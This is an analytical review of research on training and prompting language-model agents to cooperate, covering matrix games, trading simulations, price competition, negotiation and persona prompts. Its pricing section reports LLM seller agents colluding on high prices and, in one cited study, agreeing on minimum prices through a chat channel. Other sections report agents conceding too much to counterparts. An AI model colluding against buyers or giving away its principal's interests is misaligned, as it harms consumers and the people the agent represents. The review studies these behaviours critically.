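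Reversing both rows and columns separated the number in each action's name from its position, and the selfish models then chose the cooperative action as often as they had previously chosen defection. A rule such as "choose the bottom row" doesn't explain this, because reversing the rows alone made little difference. The models may have relied on several cues, including the number in the name, the order of the rows and the order of the columns. A model that worked out its choice from the payoffs would have chosen the same action in every arrangement.

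Tennant and colleagues also tested the models without payoffs, telling them only that they were playing a game with another agent and had to choose action3 or action4. Most of the fine-tuned models had a preferred action that they chose more than 80 percent of the time, and the model trained on the norm favoured action3. Neither action had any consequences, so only its position in the order could make action3 "cooperative". The researchers acknowledge that the model may simply have learned to choose the first action.

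They did rule out one version of this explanation. When they repeated the selfish training with the names reversed, the model still learned to defect nearly every time, so the result didn't depend on a preference for one name that the model had before training. But the model could still have learned during training to prefer whichever name meant defection.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that language models in matrix games put too much probability on the action called A, and still favored A when the researchers switched the order of the actions. This preference was much weaker when the prompt stated the model's beliefs about the opponent's strategy. If an experiment always gives the cooperative action the same name, a model's preference for that name may therefore look like a disposition to cooperate.

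The test prompts may also have contained a mistake. All five prompts printed by Tennant and colleagues describe a previous round in which the model defected and its opponent cooperated, "so you got 4 points and A got 0 points". Those payoffs are correct for the Prisoner's Dilemma, but according to the other tables, the same moves earn 3 and 0 in the Stag Hunt, 4 and 1 in Chicken, and nothing for either player in Bach or Stravinsky and defective coordination. If the experiments used this wording, the prompt contradicted its own table in four of the five games, which would have made it harder for the model to detect the new payoffs. The mistake may be only in the printed examples. The researchers released their code, which is worth checking before relying on these results.

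### How similar the games are

An and Du (2026) argue in *MoralReason* that the long training and the similarity between the training and test games make it hard to conclude from this experiment that the model generalised. This is a fair objection to the positive results, because the test prompts had the same format as the training prompt and a model that ignored the payoffs could follow the norm in all of them. But the similarity makes the failure in defective coordination stronger evidence against generalisation, because the model failed to adjust even though only the numbers had changed.

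An and Du instead trained a model with 4 billion parameters on written moral dilemmas and rewarded its reasoning as well as its choice. The trained model more often chose the action that fitted the intended moral theory in dilemmas it had not seen, but these came from the same collection as the training dilemmas, so this test was not very distant either. Answer position could also matter here. The first of the two actions fitted duty-based ethics in 74.7 percent of the test dilemmas, so if the order stayed fixed, a model could have done fairly well by always choosing the first.

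Two games can also have similar formats but require different play. *Strategy, Not Payoffs* (Caiata, Pulyassary and colleagues, 2026) describes each game by two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is the entropy of a player's equilibrium strategy, which is 0 if the player should always choose the same action and 1 if all actions should be equally likely. The second measures how much the best response changes with the opponent's action. It is 0 when one action is always best, and in a two-action game it is 1 when each of the opponent's actions has a different best response.

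The Prisoner's Dilemma scores 0 on both measures. The other four games that Tennant and colleagues used all score 1 on the second measure, because the best choice in each depends on what the other player does. Their tests therefore looked much like the training game but required a skill that one-round reasoning about the Prisoner's Dilemma does not require.

Caiata and colleagues measured transfer on a much larger scale. They trained a separate copy of each of 49 language models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on each of 15 games, using 20,000 examples per game. Every copy then played all 15 games, with 2,000 new payoff tables per game. They labeled the actions with random letters and listed them in random order, so preferring a particular letter or position could not help.

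For each payoff table, the researchers calculated a Nash equilibrium, drew an action from it and trained the model by imitation to give that action. They then measured how far the model's probabilities were from the equilibrium in the other games, and compared this error with the model's error before training. A model trained this way on the Prisoner's Dilemma learns to defect. The training directly teaches unconditional cooperation only in the Harmony Game, where cooperation is dominant.

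Training on the Prisoner's Dilemma helped a great deal in Deadlock and Compromise, and training on either of those helped in the other two games. Defection is the dominant action in all three. There was no meaningful transfer in either direction between these games and the Harmony Game, although the Harmony Game also scores 0 on both measures. A model that had learned to find the dominant action would have done well in all four. The models seem to have learned something narrower, closer to "choose the self-interested action" or "choose the cooperative one", which they could identify from the payoffs without labels.

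The combination of training game and test game explained 77.1 percent of the variation in transfer, while the choice of model explained only 2.8 percent. Most of that 77.1 percent came from how the two games fitted together, and less from some games being better to train on or easier to improve. This makes it doubtful that any one game is best for teaching cooperation, at least for models this small. The two measures of required play predicted transfer to an unfamiliar game better than a simple baseline built from the games' names, but the four payoffs R, S, T and P did not.

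Caiata and colleagues measured success by closeness to equilibrium, which is not the same as good play. Where a game has several equilibria, they used the mixed one, even in Chicken, where two selfish players who follow it can crash often. Chicken, Pure Coordination and a game about entering a market were the most useful games to train on. One reason may be that more than half of the 15 games have mixed targets, so learning to spread probability over both actions brings a model closer to many of them, even without any understanding of the games.

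This study included zero-sum games, matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, which Tennant and colleagues left out. Matching pennies would have been a useful addition to their tests because an opponent that knows a player habitually chooses C can exploit the habit. Against an opponent that moves at random, however, every strategy averages zero, including always choosing C.

### Making the payoffs matter in training

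Every training prompt that Tennant and colleagues used had the same payoffs, so the model could ignore the payoff table without losing reward. One remedy is to vary the payoffs during training. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) changes them at every step and compares two training methods. In the first, the model imitates the answers of a program that solves the game. In the second, it earns more reward the less an opponent could exploit its strategy.

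Imitation worked better when the test games were like the training games, but rewarding low exploitability can work better when the payoffs change. The paper proves a result that may explain this: a tiny change in a payoff can make the solver's answer jump, while exploitability changes only slightly. Suppose T in the Prisoner's Dilemma table falls from 3.01 to 2.99. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, so the "right" answer may flip from D to C, yet the wrong answer against a cooperator loses only 0.01 points. A model that learns from the size of such losses can treat the two tables as nearly the same game.

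This teaches a model to avoid losses, which isn't the same as cooperating. Neither player is exploited when both defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, or when both keep to the worse equilibrium in defective coordination. A designer who wanted high joint payoffs would have to reward them too, and train on payoff tables where C is sometimes the wrong choice.

Asking a model questions about the payoff table is a more direct way to make it read the table. Huh and Mohapatra (2025), in *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, trained a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on classic games, including matching pennies. Part of the training rewarded correct answers to questions such as what payoff the other player would get from a given pair of moves, or which action is best given the other player's choice. A model with a fixed habit would fail many of these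 questions, so the habit would stop earning rewards.

Extending the original method to more players has proved difficult. In *beyond single agent safety training llm agents to cooperate*, a 2026 funding proposal, a researcher named Yves describes training models with moral rewards on several social dilemmas, hoping they will manage a shared resource in larger groups. Yves reports that training on single decisions in two-player games had not transferred. This is an informal report of unfinished work, but *Pedagogical Games* (2026) likewise found that models generalised after training on repeated public goods games but not after training on two-player games of reciprocity.

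### Training a model to exploit a cooperator

If a model can carry cooperation learned in one setting over to others, it might also carry over selfishness. Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans (2025), in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, trained a model to earn as much as possible in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to defect, which maximizes its own payoff if the opponent never retaliates.

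The researchers then compared the model before and after training on three other tasks. The first was the Dictator Game. The second was Social Value Orientation, a test in which people choose between allocations of money or points to themselves and someone else. Their choices show roughly how much weight they give the other person. The third was the Narcissistic Admiration and Rivalry Questionnaire, which asks people how much they seek admiration and see others as rivals. The trained model was consistently more selfish and individualistic across these tasks.

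The change is in the same direction as in the human experiment by Peysakhovich and Rand, in which people who had practised in an uncooperative environment gave less in the Dictator Game than people who had practised in a cooperative one. The other player makes no move in that game, so a rule such as tit-for-tat has nothing to respond to, and a lower weight on the other player's payoff would explain the change more easily. The questionnaire is weaker evidence than the two allocation tasks, because a model can describe itself as a rival without choosing any differently when its choices affect someone else's payoff.

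Tennant and colleagues also reported evidence that selfish motives learned in one setting can appear in others. When they told the models, without giving any payoffs, that an opponent had just chosen action3, those trained on their own payoff chose action4 more often than chance. However, the numbers were in the same order as in training, so a learned preference for the higher-numbered action would produce the same result. That explanation is harder to apply to the model that Jiao and colleagues trained, since dividing money and answering a personality questionnaire do not involve choosing between the two moves it had practised.

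## Fine-tuned models in trading, pricing and text worlds

A payoff table shows an agent what each action leads to, but an agent that trades, sets prices or acts in a written story has to work out for itself what counts as cooperating and whom its actions affect. Recent studies have trained language models on simple games and then tested them in these settings.

### Fewer harmful actions in text environments

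*Pedagogical Games* tested the largest change of setting. The researchers used moral rewards to train models on purely numerical games with no moral language, then placed them in interactive text environments on unrelated subjects. The trained models took up to 35 percent fewer harmful actions, but only when they had trained on repeated public goods games rather than two-player reciprocity games, and when the complexity of the training games suited the model's ability.

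One possible explanation is that a model can learn reciprocity in two-player games as a rule for responding to one partner's last move, and a text environment may have no such partner. In a public goods game, a contribution benefits everyone in the group, and a player cannot withhold it from just one member. Training on this game may teach a model to consider how its actions affect people in general.

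Harmful actions are a better measure of how outsiders fare than two players' joint payoff. But a model that became more hesitant would also do less harm, so the 35 percent reduction would be more informative alongside the model's task completion rate. It is also the largest reduction, not the average.

### A model trained to argue for cooperation

In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did get transfer from a Prisoner's Dilemma, but one in which the players talk. In this version, the Red-Black Game, two teams of five play ten rounds. Each team's members speak in turn, then vote on whether the team should cooperate. If both teams cooperate, each gains 3 points, and if both defect, each loses 3. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. In three of the rounds, the points are multiplied by three, five and ten respectively.

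The researchers had a large model, Kimi-K2, write arguments for cooperation in simulated games, and trained the smaller Qwen3-14B to imitate them. They then put one trained copy, which they call a seed agent, on a team with four unmodified copies. The team's cooperation rate rose from 24.8 to 62.2 percent in scenarios not used in training. A team of five seed agents cooperated in 95.6 percent of rounds. Five copies trained on general reasoning problems cooperated in only 31 percent, so the increase depended on the content of the training.

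The seed influenced its teammates mainly through its arguments. When it could announce its vote but not argue for it, the team's cooperation rate was only 38 percent. Arguments for defection were just as effective. A seed trained to argue for defection reduced cooperation in a team of Llama models from 62 to 13 percent.

Every training example ended with a vote to cooperate, even when the other team had just defected. To stop the model from learning tit-for-tat, Hsing and colleagues filtered out retaliatory reasoning and scored games partly by how often the team kept cooperating after a defection. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma table used earlier, cooperating always raises the joint payoff (here by 6 points in an ordinary round), so a habit of cooperating and a concern for the joint payoff lead to the same votes. The test scenarios, about trade tariffs and shared computing power, have the same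 payoff order as a Prisoner's Dilemma, so they cannot distinguish the habit from the concern either.

The paper is inconsistent about the opponent, so it is hard to tell how the seed fares against defectors. One caption states that the other team always defected in the main experiments. But when the researchers silenced the seeds, some teams cooperated in half their rounds and the two teams' joint score was 0. The best possible joint score at that rate against a constant defector is −30, while two teams that each cooperate half the time would score 0 on average.

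If the other team always defected, the seed's success lowered its own team's score. Against such an opponent, a team that always defects loses 75 points over the game, and so does the opponent. A team that always cooperates loses 150, and the opponent gains 150. Cooperating therefore raises the joint score from −150 to 0, and the tariff and computing scenarios do instruct the agents to maximise the total for both sides. But a principal who cared only about the cooperating team's score would lose twice as much. If the two teams were instead alike, the cooperation rates don't show what happens when a seed plays a team that always defects.

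### Trading sugar for spice

Hsing and colleagues then moved the trained model, with no further training, to Sugarscape, a simulated world in which 100 agents gather sugar and spice on a grid and trade in pairs. Every agent needs both to survive, but half use up sugar faster and half use up spice faster. After two agents agree on a trade, each can still break its promise. One population contained only trained agents and the other only unmodified ones. Every agent received the same instructions to gather as much as possible for itself and to treat trust as a liability.

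| | Trained agents | Unmodified agents |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters that ended in a trade | 91.5% | 21.6% |
| Agents that died of old age, not hunger | 85% | 13% |
| Average lifespan, in time steps | 72.4 | 44.3 |
| Average wealth at death | 144.6 | 47.5 |

The trained agents did better than the unmodified agents, even by the selfish standard in their instructions. The unmodified agents followed the spirit of those instructions more closely, but they failed to make most of the trades they needed and mostly starved. This is good evidence that the learned cooperation carried over correctly to a world where trade benefits both sides.

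But when its partners accept most offers and keep their promises, an agent in this world does well by doing the same. The trained agents met only other trained agents, so none had to deal with an unmodified agent trying to exploit it. The trade rate also doesn't reflect the terms of the trades, so an agent that gave away ten units of sugar for one of spice would raise the rate as much as one that struck a fair bargain.

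In a second experiment, the researchers mixed trained agents with unmodified ones that had neutral instructions. Trained and neutral agents traded in 76 to 83 percent of their encounters with each other, compared with 30 to 38 percent when two neutral agents met. The neutral agents traded much better with each other late in the simulation only when half the population was trained. However, the trained agents also had instructions to help others and to accept bad deals from agents close to death, so some of the effect may come from the prompt. The researchers wanted to see whether cooperation would spread, so they reported how the neutral agents fared. Testing whether the trained agents can protect themselves would require placing a few among unmodified exploiters and recording the trained agents' own wealth.

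Hsing and colleagues also tried a public goods game. The average contribution of the unmodified agents rose from 58.5 with no seeds to 73.4 with four. Contributing more is the cooperative choice there too, so none of their tests includes a game in which the seed should have argued against cooperating. They acknowledge that spreading cooperation can do harm when the shared norm is harmful, and that they don't know how the seeds would respond to deliberate deception.

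### Training on many payoff tables

Lu and colleagues avoided one weakness of the experiment by Tennant and colleagues, in which every training prompt had the same payoffs. They trained two versions of GPT-4o on 400 examples each, with a different payoff table in each example. The rational version learned the choices of a selfish player, and the moral version learned those of *homo moralis* with a degree of morality κ of 1/2. Every game was a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves after seeing the other's choice. An and Du criticise both studies for training only on the model's final output, but Lu and colleagues also included the calculation behind each choice in their training answers.

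Their tests on six further Prisoner's Dilemmas show that the moral version responded to payoffs. When the first player cooperated, the original GPT-4o also cooperated at least 90 percent of the time in all six games. The moral version always cooperated in five of them but did so only 32 percent of the time in the sixth, where T was 90, R was 45, P was 15 and S was 10. That is the only game of the six where T + S is larger than 2R. If everyone cooperated when moving first and defected when moving second, they would average 50 points, compared with 45 for mutual cooperation. A moralist should therefore defect as second mover in this game, while an agent that cooperates out of habit would still cooperate.

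The moral version did not follow the formula exactly. In the table with T = 90, R = 55 and S = 10, it predicted that nine in ten first movers would cooperate. Defecting against them would gain 31.5 points on average, while the moral term would lose only 10, so a player following the formula would defect, but the model always cooperated. The rational version also seems to have learned a fixed response. It cooperated every time it moved first, although its stated predictions about the other player made defection the better choice. Lu and colleagues suggest that its training included too many tables in which cooperating first was best.

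They also asked the models about self-driving cars that must choose between their passengers and a larger number of pedestrians. On a scale from 0 to 100, the moral version's willingness to buy a car that saves the most lives was 66 with a family member riding along and 67 with a coworker. Training on selfish choices in games had changed the rational version's answers without making them consistently selfish. Its willingness to buy the same car was 20 with a family member and 87.5 with a coworker, which looks self-interested, but its willingness to buy a car that always protects its passengers was close to zero in both cases, and a selfish buyer ought to want that car.

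### When sellers cooperate

Lu and colleagues then had pairs of agents sell competing products for 300 rounds. Each unit cost 1 to supply. In the one-round equilibrium, both sellers charge 1.47, which economists call the Nash price. If they set prices as a single firm would, both charge 1.93, the monopoly price.

For the sellers, choosing between these two prices is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means charging the monopoly price of 1.93. Under the study's demand formula, each earns about 34 per round if both charge 1.93 and 22 if both charge 1.47. If only one charges 1.47, that seller earns 37 and the other earns 12.

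This payoff table leaves out the buyers. Their gain, called consumer surplus, is the difference between what the products are worth to them and what they pay. Moving from the Nash price to the monopoly price raises the sellers' joint profit by about 23 per round and lowers consumer surplus by about 39. Part of the buyers' loss goes to the sellers, and the rest goes to no one because some people stop buying a product that is worth more to them than it costs to supply.

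The researchers used two prompts adapted from earlier work. The "collusive" prompt emphasised protecting long-run profit, and the "competitive" one encouraged exploration and mentioned that undercutting a rival increases sales. The prices below are averages over the last 20 rounds of three runs. The last column applies the demand formula to those averages. The same formula gives 72 at the Nash price and 33 at the monopoly price.

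| Sellers | Price, collusive prompt | Price, competitive prompt | Consumer surplus, collusive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two original GPT-4o agents | 1.84 | 1.53 | 39 |
| Two rational agents | 1.73 | 1.48 | 49 |
| Two moral agents | 1.64 | 1.44 | 56 |

Under the collusive prompt, the sellers' joint payoff was highest with the original model and lowest with the moral agents. Buyers would rank them in the opposite order. The moral agents colluded less, but they still charged more than the Nash price. Under the competitive prompt, they charged slightly less than the Nash price.

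The preference that the researchers trained into the moral agents cannot explain their low prices, though Lu and colleagues consider those prices consistent with a preference for outcomes that everyone could adopt. The *homo moralis* formula covers only the sellers. It takes into account what a seller would earn if the other seller charged the same price, which makes high prices more attractive. With this demand formula, two sellers with κ = 1/2 would settle at about 1.71, as would two with a prosocial weight of 1/2 on each other's profit. Two with κ = 1 would charge the full monopoly price. The moral agents charged less than 1.71 under both prompts.

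The moral agents may have learned a broader idea of morality that includes buyers. If they gave everyone's gains equal weight, the best price would be the cost of supply, so even partial concern for buyers would pull prices down. A simpler possibility is that fine-tuning made the models less responsive to the prompt. The gap between the two prompts was 0.31 for the original model, 0.25 for the rational agents and 0.20 for the moral ones, and the moral agents tended to stay at a price once they had settled on it. With only three runs per condition, chance differences in where they settled could affect the results a good deal. The agents wrote down their reasons in every round, so searching those notes for concern about buyers would help decide between these explanations.

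Under the collusive prompt, a moral agent charged 1.68 when paired with a rational one, more than when paired with a copy of itself. The rational agent charged 1.66 and earned slightly more. Lu and colleagues attribute the rational agent's advantage to the moral agent's rigidity, which made it safe to keep prices high.

### Collusion without training on games

The original GPT-4o's high prices match other findings. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), pricing agents built on language models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level without being told to collude. Seemingly harmless phrases in the prompt greatly affected how high prices went. The results extended to auctions. In *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, a forum post about a simulated market, models from every major developer were given only the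 goal of maximising their own profit, and they used an optional chat channel to agree on minimum prices.

These agents may not have cared about each other. Fish and colleagues found that concern about price wars was one reason for the high prices, and even a selfish seller has good reason not to undercut a rival it expects to retaliate. Removing a cooperative disposition might therefore leave the collusion in place, but training sellers to value each other's payoffs would give them another reason to keep prices high.

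Whether language models keep prices high also depends on how sellers deploy them. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market where all buyers go to the cheapest seller. In this market, most ordinary learning algorithms end up charging close to cost. Language-model agents could keep prices high against copies of themselves when they saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every round. Other agents moved towards competitive prices when they saw only summaries of their own past profits and periodically chose the probabilities used to draw their next prices.

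Bichler and colleagues explain that agents that can see a record of their rival's prices can easily keep up a high-price convention, while agents working from profit summaries mostly learn that their high prices failed to sell. When the researchers paired different kinds of agent, one sometimes set a high price and the other repeatedly undercut it slightly to win the customers, which could keep both prices above cost.

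Two copies of one model may also collude more easily than two different agents. In *LLM Collusion*, Cao and Hu (2026) developed a theory of how sellers who delegate pricing to the same pre-trained model can come to collude. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that differences between agents generally weaken collusion, but that a difference in model size can strengthen it, because the larger model sets a high price and the smaller one follows.

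The same paper tested a short instruction to avoid collusion, without explaining how. Prices fell to between 1.03 and 1.05, below the Nash price and close to cost. This helps buyers, but a firm that only wanted its agent to obey the law would have given up nearly all its profit. The agents went from cooperating too much with the other seller to competing harder than their principals' interests required.

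### Conceding too much

In a negotiation, an agent that is too cooperative harms the party it represents. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) judges agents that bargain with suppliers by whether they advance their own firm's interests. It compares their deals with a game-theoretic equilibrium to determine whether an agent created value, gave it to the other side, or destroyed it by delaying or by accepting a deal worse than no deal. A count of agreements, such as the trade rate in Sugarscape, cannot distinguish creating value from giving it away.

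*TERMS-Bench* (2026) shows that counting agreements can be misleading. Of the 13 language models it tested, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro reached agreement most often, in 99.9 percent of cases. But among the models that nearly always reached a deal, it had the lowest score for surplus captured, at 0.52. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest in that group, at 0.69. Every model captured less surplus when the other side's messages contained informative cues, which should help a good negotiator. Friendly messages led the models to concede too much.

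Misunderstanding the other side does not seem to cause these concessions. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), agents told about their partner's preferences used this information accurately from early on, but they often gave the partner what it wanted without getting something valuable in return. The better-informed side often got less in return for its concessions. Requiring agents to name what they wanted in exchange made individual moves look more strategic but did not make the final agreements more efficient.

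*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) suggests that the cause may be reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training assistants on people's ratings of their answers. People tend to prefer agreeable answers, so the method can teach a model to go along with whoever it is talking to. When the model carries that disposition from training into a negotiation, it costs the user money. The explanation is plausible, but a direct test would compare the same model's concessions before and after such training.

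Conceding readily doesn't always lead to a poor result. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), GPT-4o agents could match people's surplus, although the agents made generous offers to win acceptance and people paid more attention to fairness. Statistical agents built for the task did better than both. The paper warns that in longer relationships, partners could learn how easily the agent gives way and exploit its generosity.

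*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) concludes from earlier research that language models generally negotiate well, despite some limitations. It cites an experiment by Zhu and colleagues with more than 200 people, who preferred an AI adviser that left them in control but got better results when an AI negotiated for them. An agent can therefore concede more than a skilled negotiator would and still get a better result than the person it represents would have gotten without it.

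## Instructions, lessons and framings given in the prompt

Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. A designer can also use the prompt to encourage cooperation without changing the weights, by telling the model to be cooperative, giving it advice drawn from earlier games, or describing the game as a story.

An instruction to cooperate stays in the prompt when the game changes, so the model can work out again what cooperating means with the new payoffs. A model trained to cooperate has no such reminder. If a prompted model plays several games well, it can interpret the instruction, but training it on one of those games might still give it only a habit, as happened when Tennant and colleagues rewarded a model for the joint payoff. A prompted disposition also disappears when someone deletes the prompt. The prompting experiments closest to real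 transfer put something learned in one game into the prompt for another.

### Lessons from earlier games

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) ran an experiment of this kind in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*. Four models (Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3) played together in groups of four. Their final task was a ten-round public goods game with punishment. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put in a pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Players could then pay to punish each other, and each token spent took three from the target.

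Some groups played only this game. Others first played simpler dilemmas: a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs, the same game with all four players, and a short public goods game without punishment. After each stage, another model, Claude Opus 4.1, wrote a lesson of two or three sentences based on the record of play, and the researchers added it to the players' next prompts. These were the average payoffs in the final stage:

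| What came before | Tokens per player |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 211.7 |
| Short public goods game, with a lesson | 199.0 |
| The same games in random order, with lessons | 182.0 |
| All three simpler games in order, with lessons | 153.6 |
| All three simpler games in order, with neutral lessons | 251.1 |

The full sequence lowered payoffs by 27.4 percent. The neutral lessons were generic sentences such as "Consider your options carefully", so the content of Claude's lessons caused the harm. Madmoun and Lahlou call the problem "learned pessimism", meaning that agents learned to expect betrayal in the short games and still expected it in a longer one where cooperation had a better chance. It appeared in 62 percent of the coded reasoning traces from the full sequence and in under 5 percent of those with neutral lessons. One DeepSeek agent cited the lessons from the four-player Prisoner's Dilemma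 as its reason for defecting in the first round.

Some lessons were doubtful even for the game they came from. In one trial, all four players cooperated at the start of the Prisoner's Dilemma and all defected in the last round. Claude concluded that defecting from the first round was the dominant strategy. But a group that did this would have earned less, because each player earns 9 points in a round when everyone cooperates and 3 when everyone defects.

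However, pessimism about cooperation cannot fully explain the low payoffs. Four players who contribute nothing and punish nobody finish with 200 tokens each, and any contribution raises the group's average. The average could fall to 153.6 only if punishment cost at least 46 tokens per player on average, so a group of consistent pessimists would have done better. The lessons may also have encouraged punishment. One lesson was that defection was optimal "without punishment mechanisms or communication", which could have suggested to players in the final game that punishment was the remedy.

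The table comparing the two kinds of lesson gives a cooperation rate of 0.0 percent for both, but players could not have averaged 251.1 tokens without contributing at least 8.5 of their 20 tokens per round on average. The rate may count only full contributions or only the last round, or it may be a mistake.

The size of the lessons' effect is also hard to judge. According to the description of the experiment, only the lessons pass from one stage to the next, so players with neutral lessons knew nothing about the earlier games. They were in almost the same position as players who had no earlier games, yet they earned 39 tokens more. In a separate test of what appears to be the same game, without lessons, players averaged 184.4. Players in the full sequence still had the lowest average of all these groups, so the lessons probably did harm, but small differences in the set-up seem to matter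 a great deal.

Madmoun and Lahlou point out that their sequence began with very short games in which defection is the equilibrium. Starting with coordination games, or using lessons written by people, might have had the opposite effect. The final game also has a known last round, so selfish players who reason backwards from it would neither contribute nor punish. "Defect" was arguably the right lesson for such players, but it was the wrong one for maximizing joint payoff, since full contribution without punishment would have given each player 320 tokens.

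The same paper shows why contributions alone are a poor measure of success. When players could each broadcast one word before choosing, contributions rose from 48 to 71 percent, but payoffs fell from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens. Without punishment, those contribution rates would have yielded about 258 and 285 tokens, respectively.

### Roles and personalities

A more common method is to give the model a character. In *The machine psychology of cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2025) assigned roles to three versions of GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. The roles ranged from a "selfless philanthropist" to a "ruthless equities trader", with three wordings of each type, and a control group had neutral prompts or none. Each character played a six-round Prisoner's Dilemma (R = 5, S = 0, T = 7, P = 3) against four simple programs. Each also played a Dictator Game.

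| Role | Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Share given in the Dictator Game |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67% | 44% |
| Cooperative | 62% | 38% |
| Control | 56% | 18% |
| Selfish | 41% | 5% |
| Competitive | 34% | 3% |

The roles ranked the same in both games. Phelps and Russell varied the names of the actions and the order they were listed in, so a preference for one name or position cannot explain the matching ranking. But being kind means giving something up in both games, and neither can show whether a "cooperative" character would know when cooperating is a mistake.

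The selfish characters did not pursue their own interests well. Against tit-for-tat, a selfish player does best by cooperating for five rounds and defecting in the last, which earns 32 points, compared with 22 for constant defection. Against a program that always cooperates, it should always defect. Yet when given a selfish role, only one of the three model versions cooperated significantly more with tit-for-tat than with the unconditional cooperator. The role seems to have affected how kind the model was in general more than what goal it pursued. The altruistic characters in the newest version cooperated at least 75 percent of the time, even with a program that always defected.

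Ichinose, Sakai and colleagues (2026) extended this work to GPT-4o and GPT-5, using the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) found that prompting for agreeableness led to cooperation in every model tested, which raised the concern that other players could exploit such agents.

Telling a model to be cooperative may add little to what training has already done. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. The neutral and cooperative strategies behaved almost identically, cooperating with each other in nearly every round, while the aggressive ones mostly defected. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026)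 found that low agreeableness changed how teams of models worked together much more than high agreeableness did, and suggests that training had already made the models about as agreeable as a prompt could. Researchers can therefore learn something about a model's trained disposition by comparing a neutral prompt with a cooperative one, but not from the cooperative prompt alone.

The strategies Willis and colleagues collected mostly cooperated first and then played something close to tit-for-tat. GPT-4o's cooperative strategies earned 1.55 points a round when they played its aggressive ones, which earned 2.09. Claude's cooperative strategies earned almost as much as its aggressive ones (1.41 against 1.42).

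Prompted characters can also change during play. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) had models talk and play three-player versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt, and gave them a personality questionnaire before and after. When another player had a malicious prompt, Llama 3.3's agreeableness score fell by 32 percentage points and DeepSeek-V3.2's by 15, while GPT-OSS-120B's did not change. Repeating the original prompt every turn made the decline worse for Llama and DeepSeek. That prompt began "You are a competitive game player", which makes this result less surprising.

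Adding statements that reflected the model's original traits largely prevented the decline. But Chang and colleagues took those statements from the same question sets they used to measure the traits, so the scores may overstate the benefit. Changes in questionnaire answers also don't show how the model would play its next game.

### Telling a model that its partner thinks alike

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told each model to maximise its own points and that the other agent's decision-making was similar to its own by a given percentage, such as 70 percent. The prompt did not ask for cooperation. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

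Suppose the other player makes the same choice as the agent with probability *s* and otherwise decides independently. If the other player matches the agent's choice, cooperating earns 1 point more than defecting (2 instead of 1). If the other player decides independently, cooperating earns 1 point less, whatever the other player does. Cooperation is therefore better when *s* is above one half. This is the *homo moralis* formula with the similarity *s* in place of the degree of morality κ, but the agent here predicts what the other player will do, whereas *homo moralis* asks what would be right if everyone did the same.

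Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Evidential decision theory treats one's own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will choose. Causal decision theory considers only what the choice causes, so it recommends defection at any level of similarity.

When the prompt didn't mention similarity, eight of the nine models defected nearly every time. Six of those eight went from full defection at 0 percent similarity to full cooperation by 60 to 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini always defected, and its reasoning followed the causal argument. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 percent similarity and not at all at 100 percent. The ninth model, the older GPT-4o, chose fairly randomly throughout.

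The researchers then tested five of the models on four other games. In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to contribute one unit. Contributions grow by half, and all three players share the total equally. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both sellers earn that price. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Selfish sellers therefore undercut each other down to 2, although both would earn more if they both chose 5.

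| Game | Effect of the similarity score | Does the response fit the game? |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Most models cooperate at high similarity | Yes, on the evidential view, though many switch later than the 50 percent threshold |
| Public goods game | Only Gemini 3 Flash cooperates often, from 60 percent | Mostly not, because the threshold is still 50 percent |
| Traveler's Dilemma | Gemini and DeepSeek respond much as before, but DeepSeek mostly undercuts at 100 percent | Partly; DeepSeek fails where cooperation should be easiest |
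| Stag Hunt | Most hunt stag without a score, and low scores discourage them | Poorly by joint payoff, because hunting stag together remains an equilibrium |
| Chicken | Most models yield every time at nearly any score above zero | Well at high similarity, less well at low |

In the public goods game, the threshold for contributing stays at 50 percent similarity. An agent that contributes loses half a unit after its own share of the return, and gains half a unit for each other player who follows. Kundu and colleagues explain the result in this game by noting that, at 50 percent similarity, both other players will follow only a quarter of the time, but the agent doesn't need both to follow to break even. The models that refused to contribute at high similarity were not applying the reasoning that led them to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

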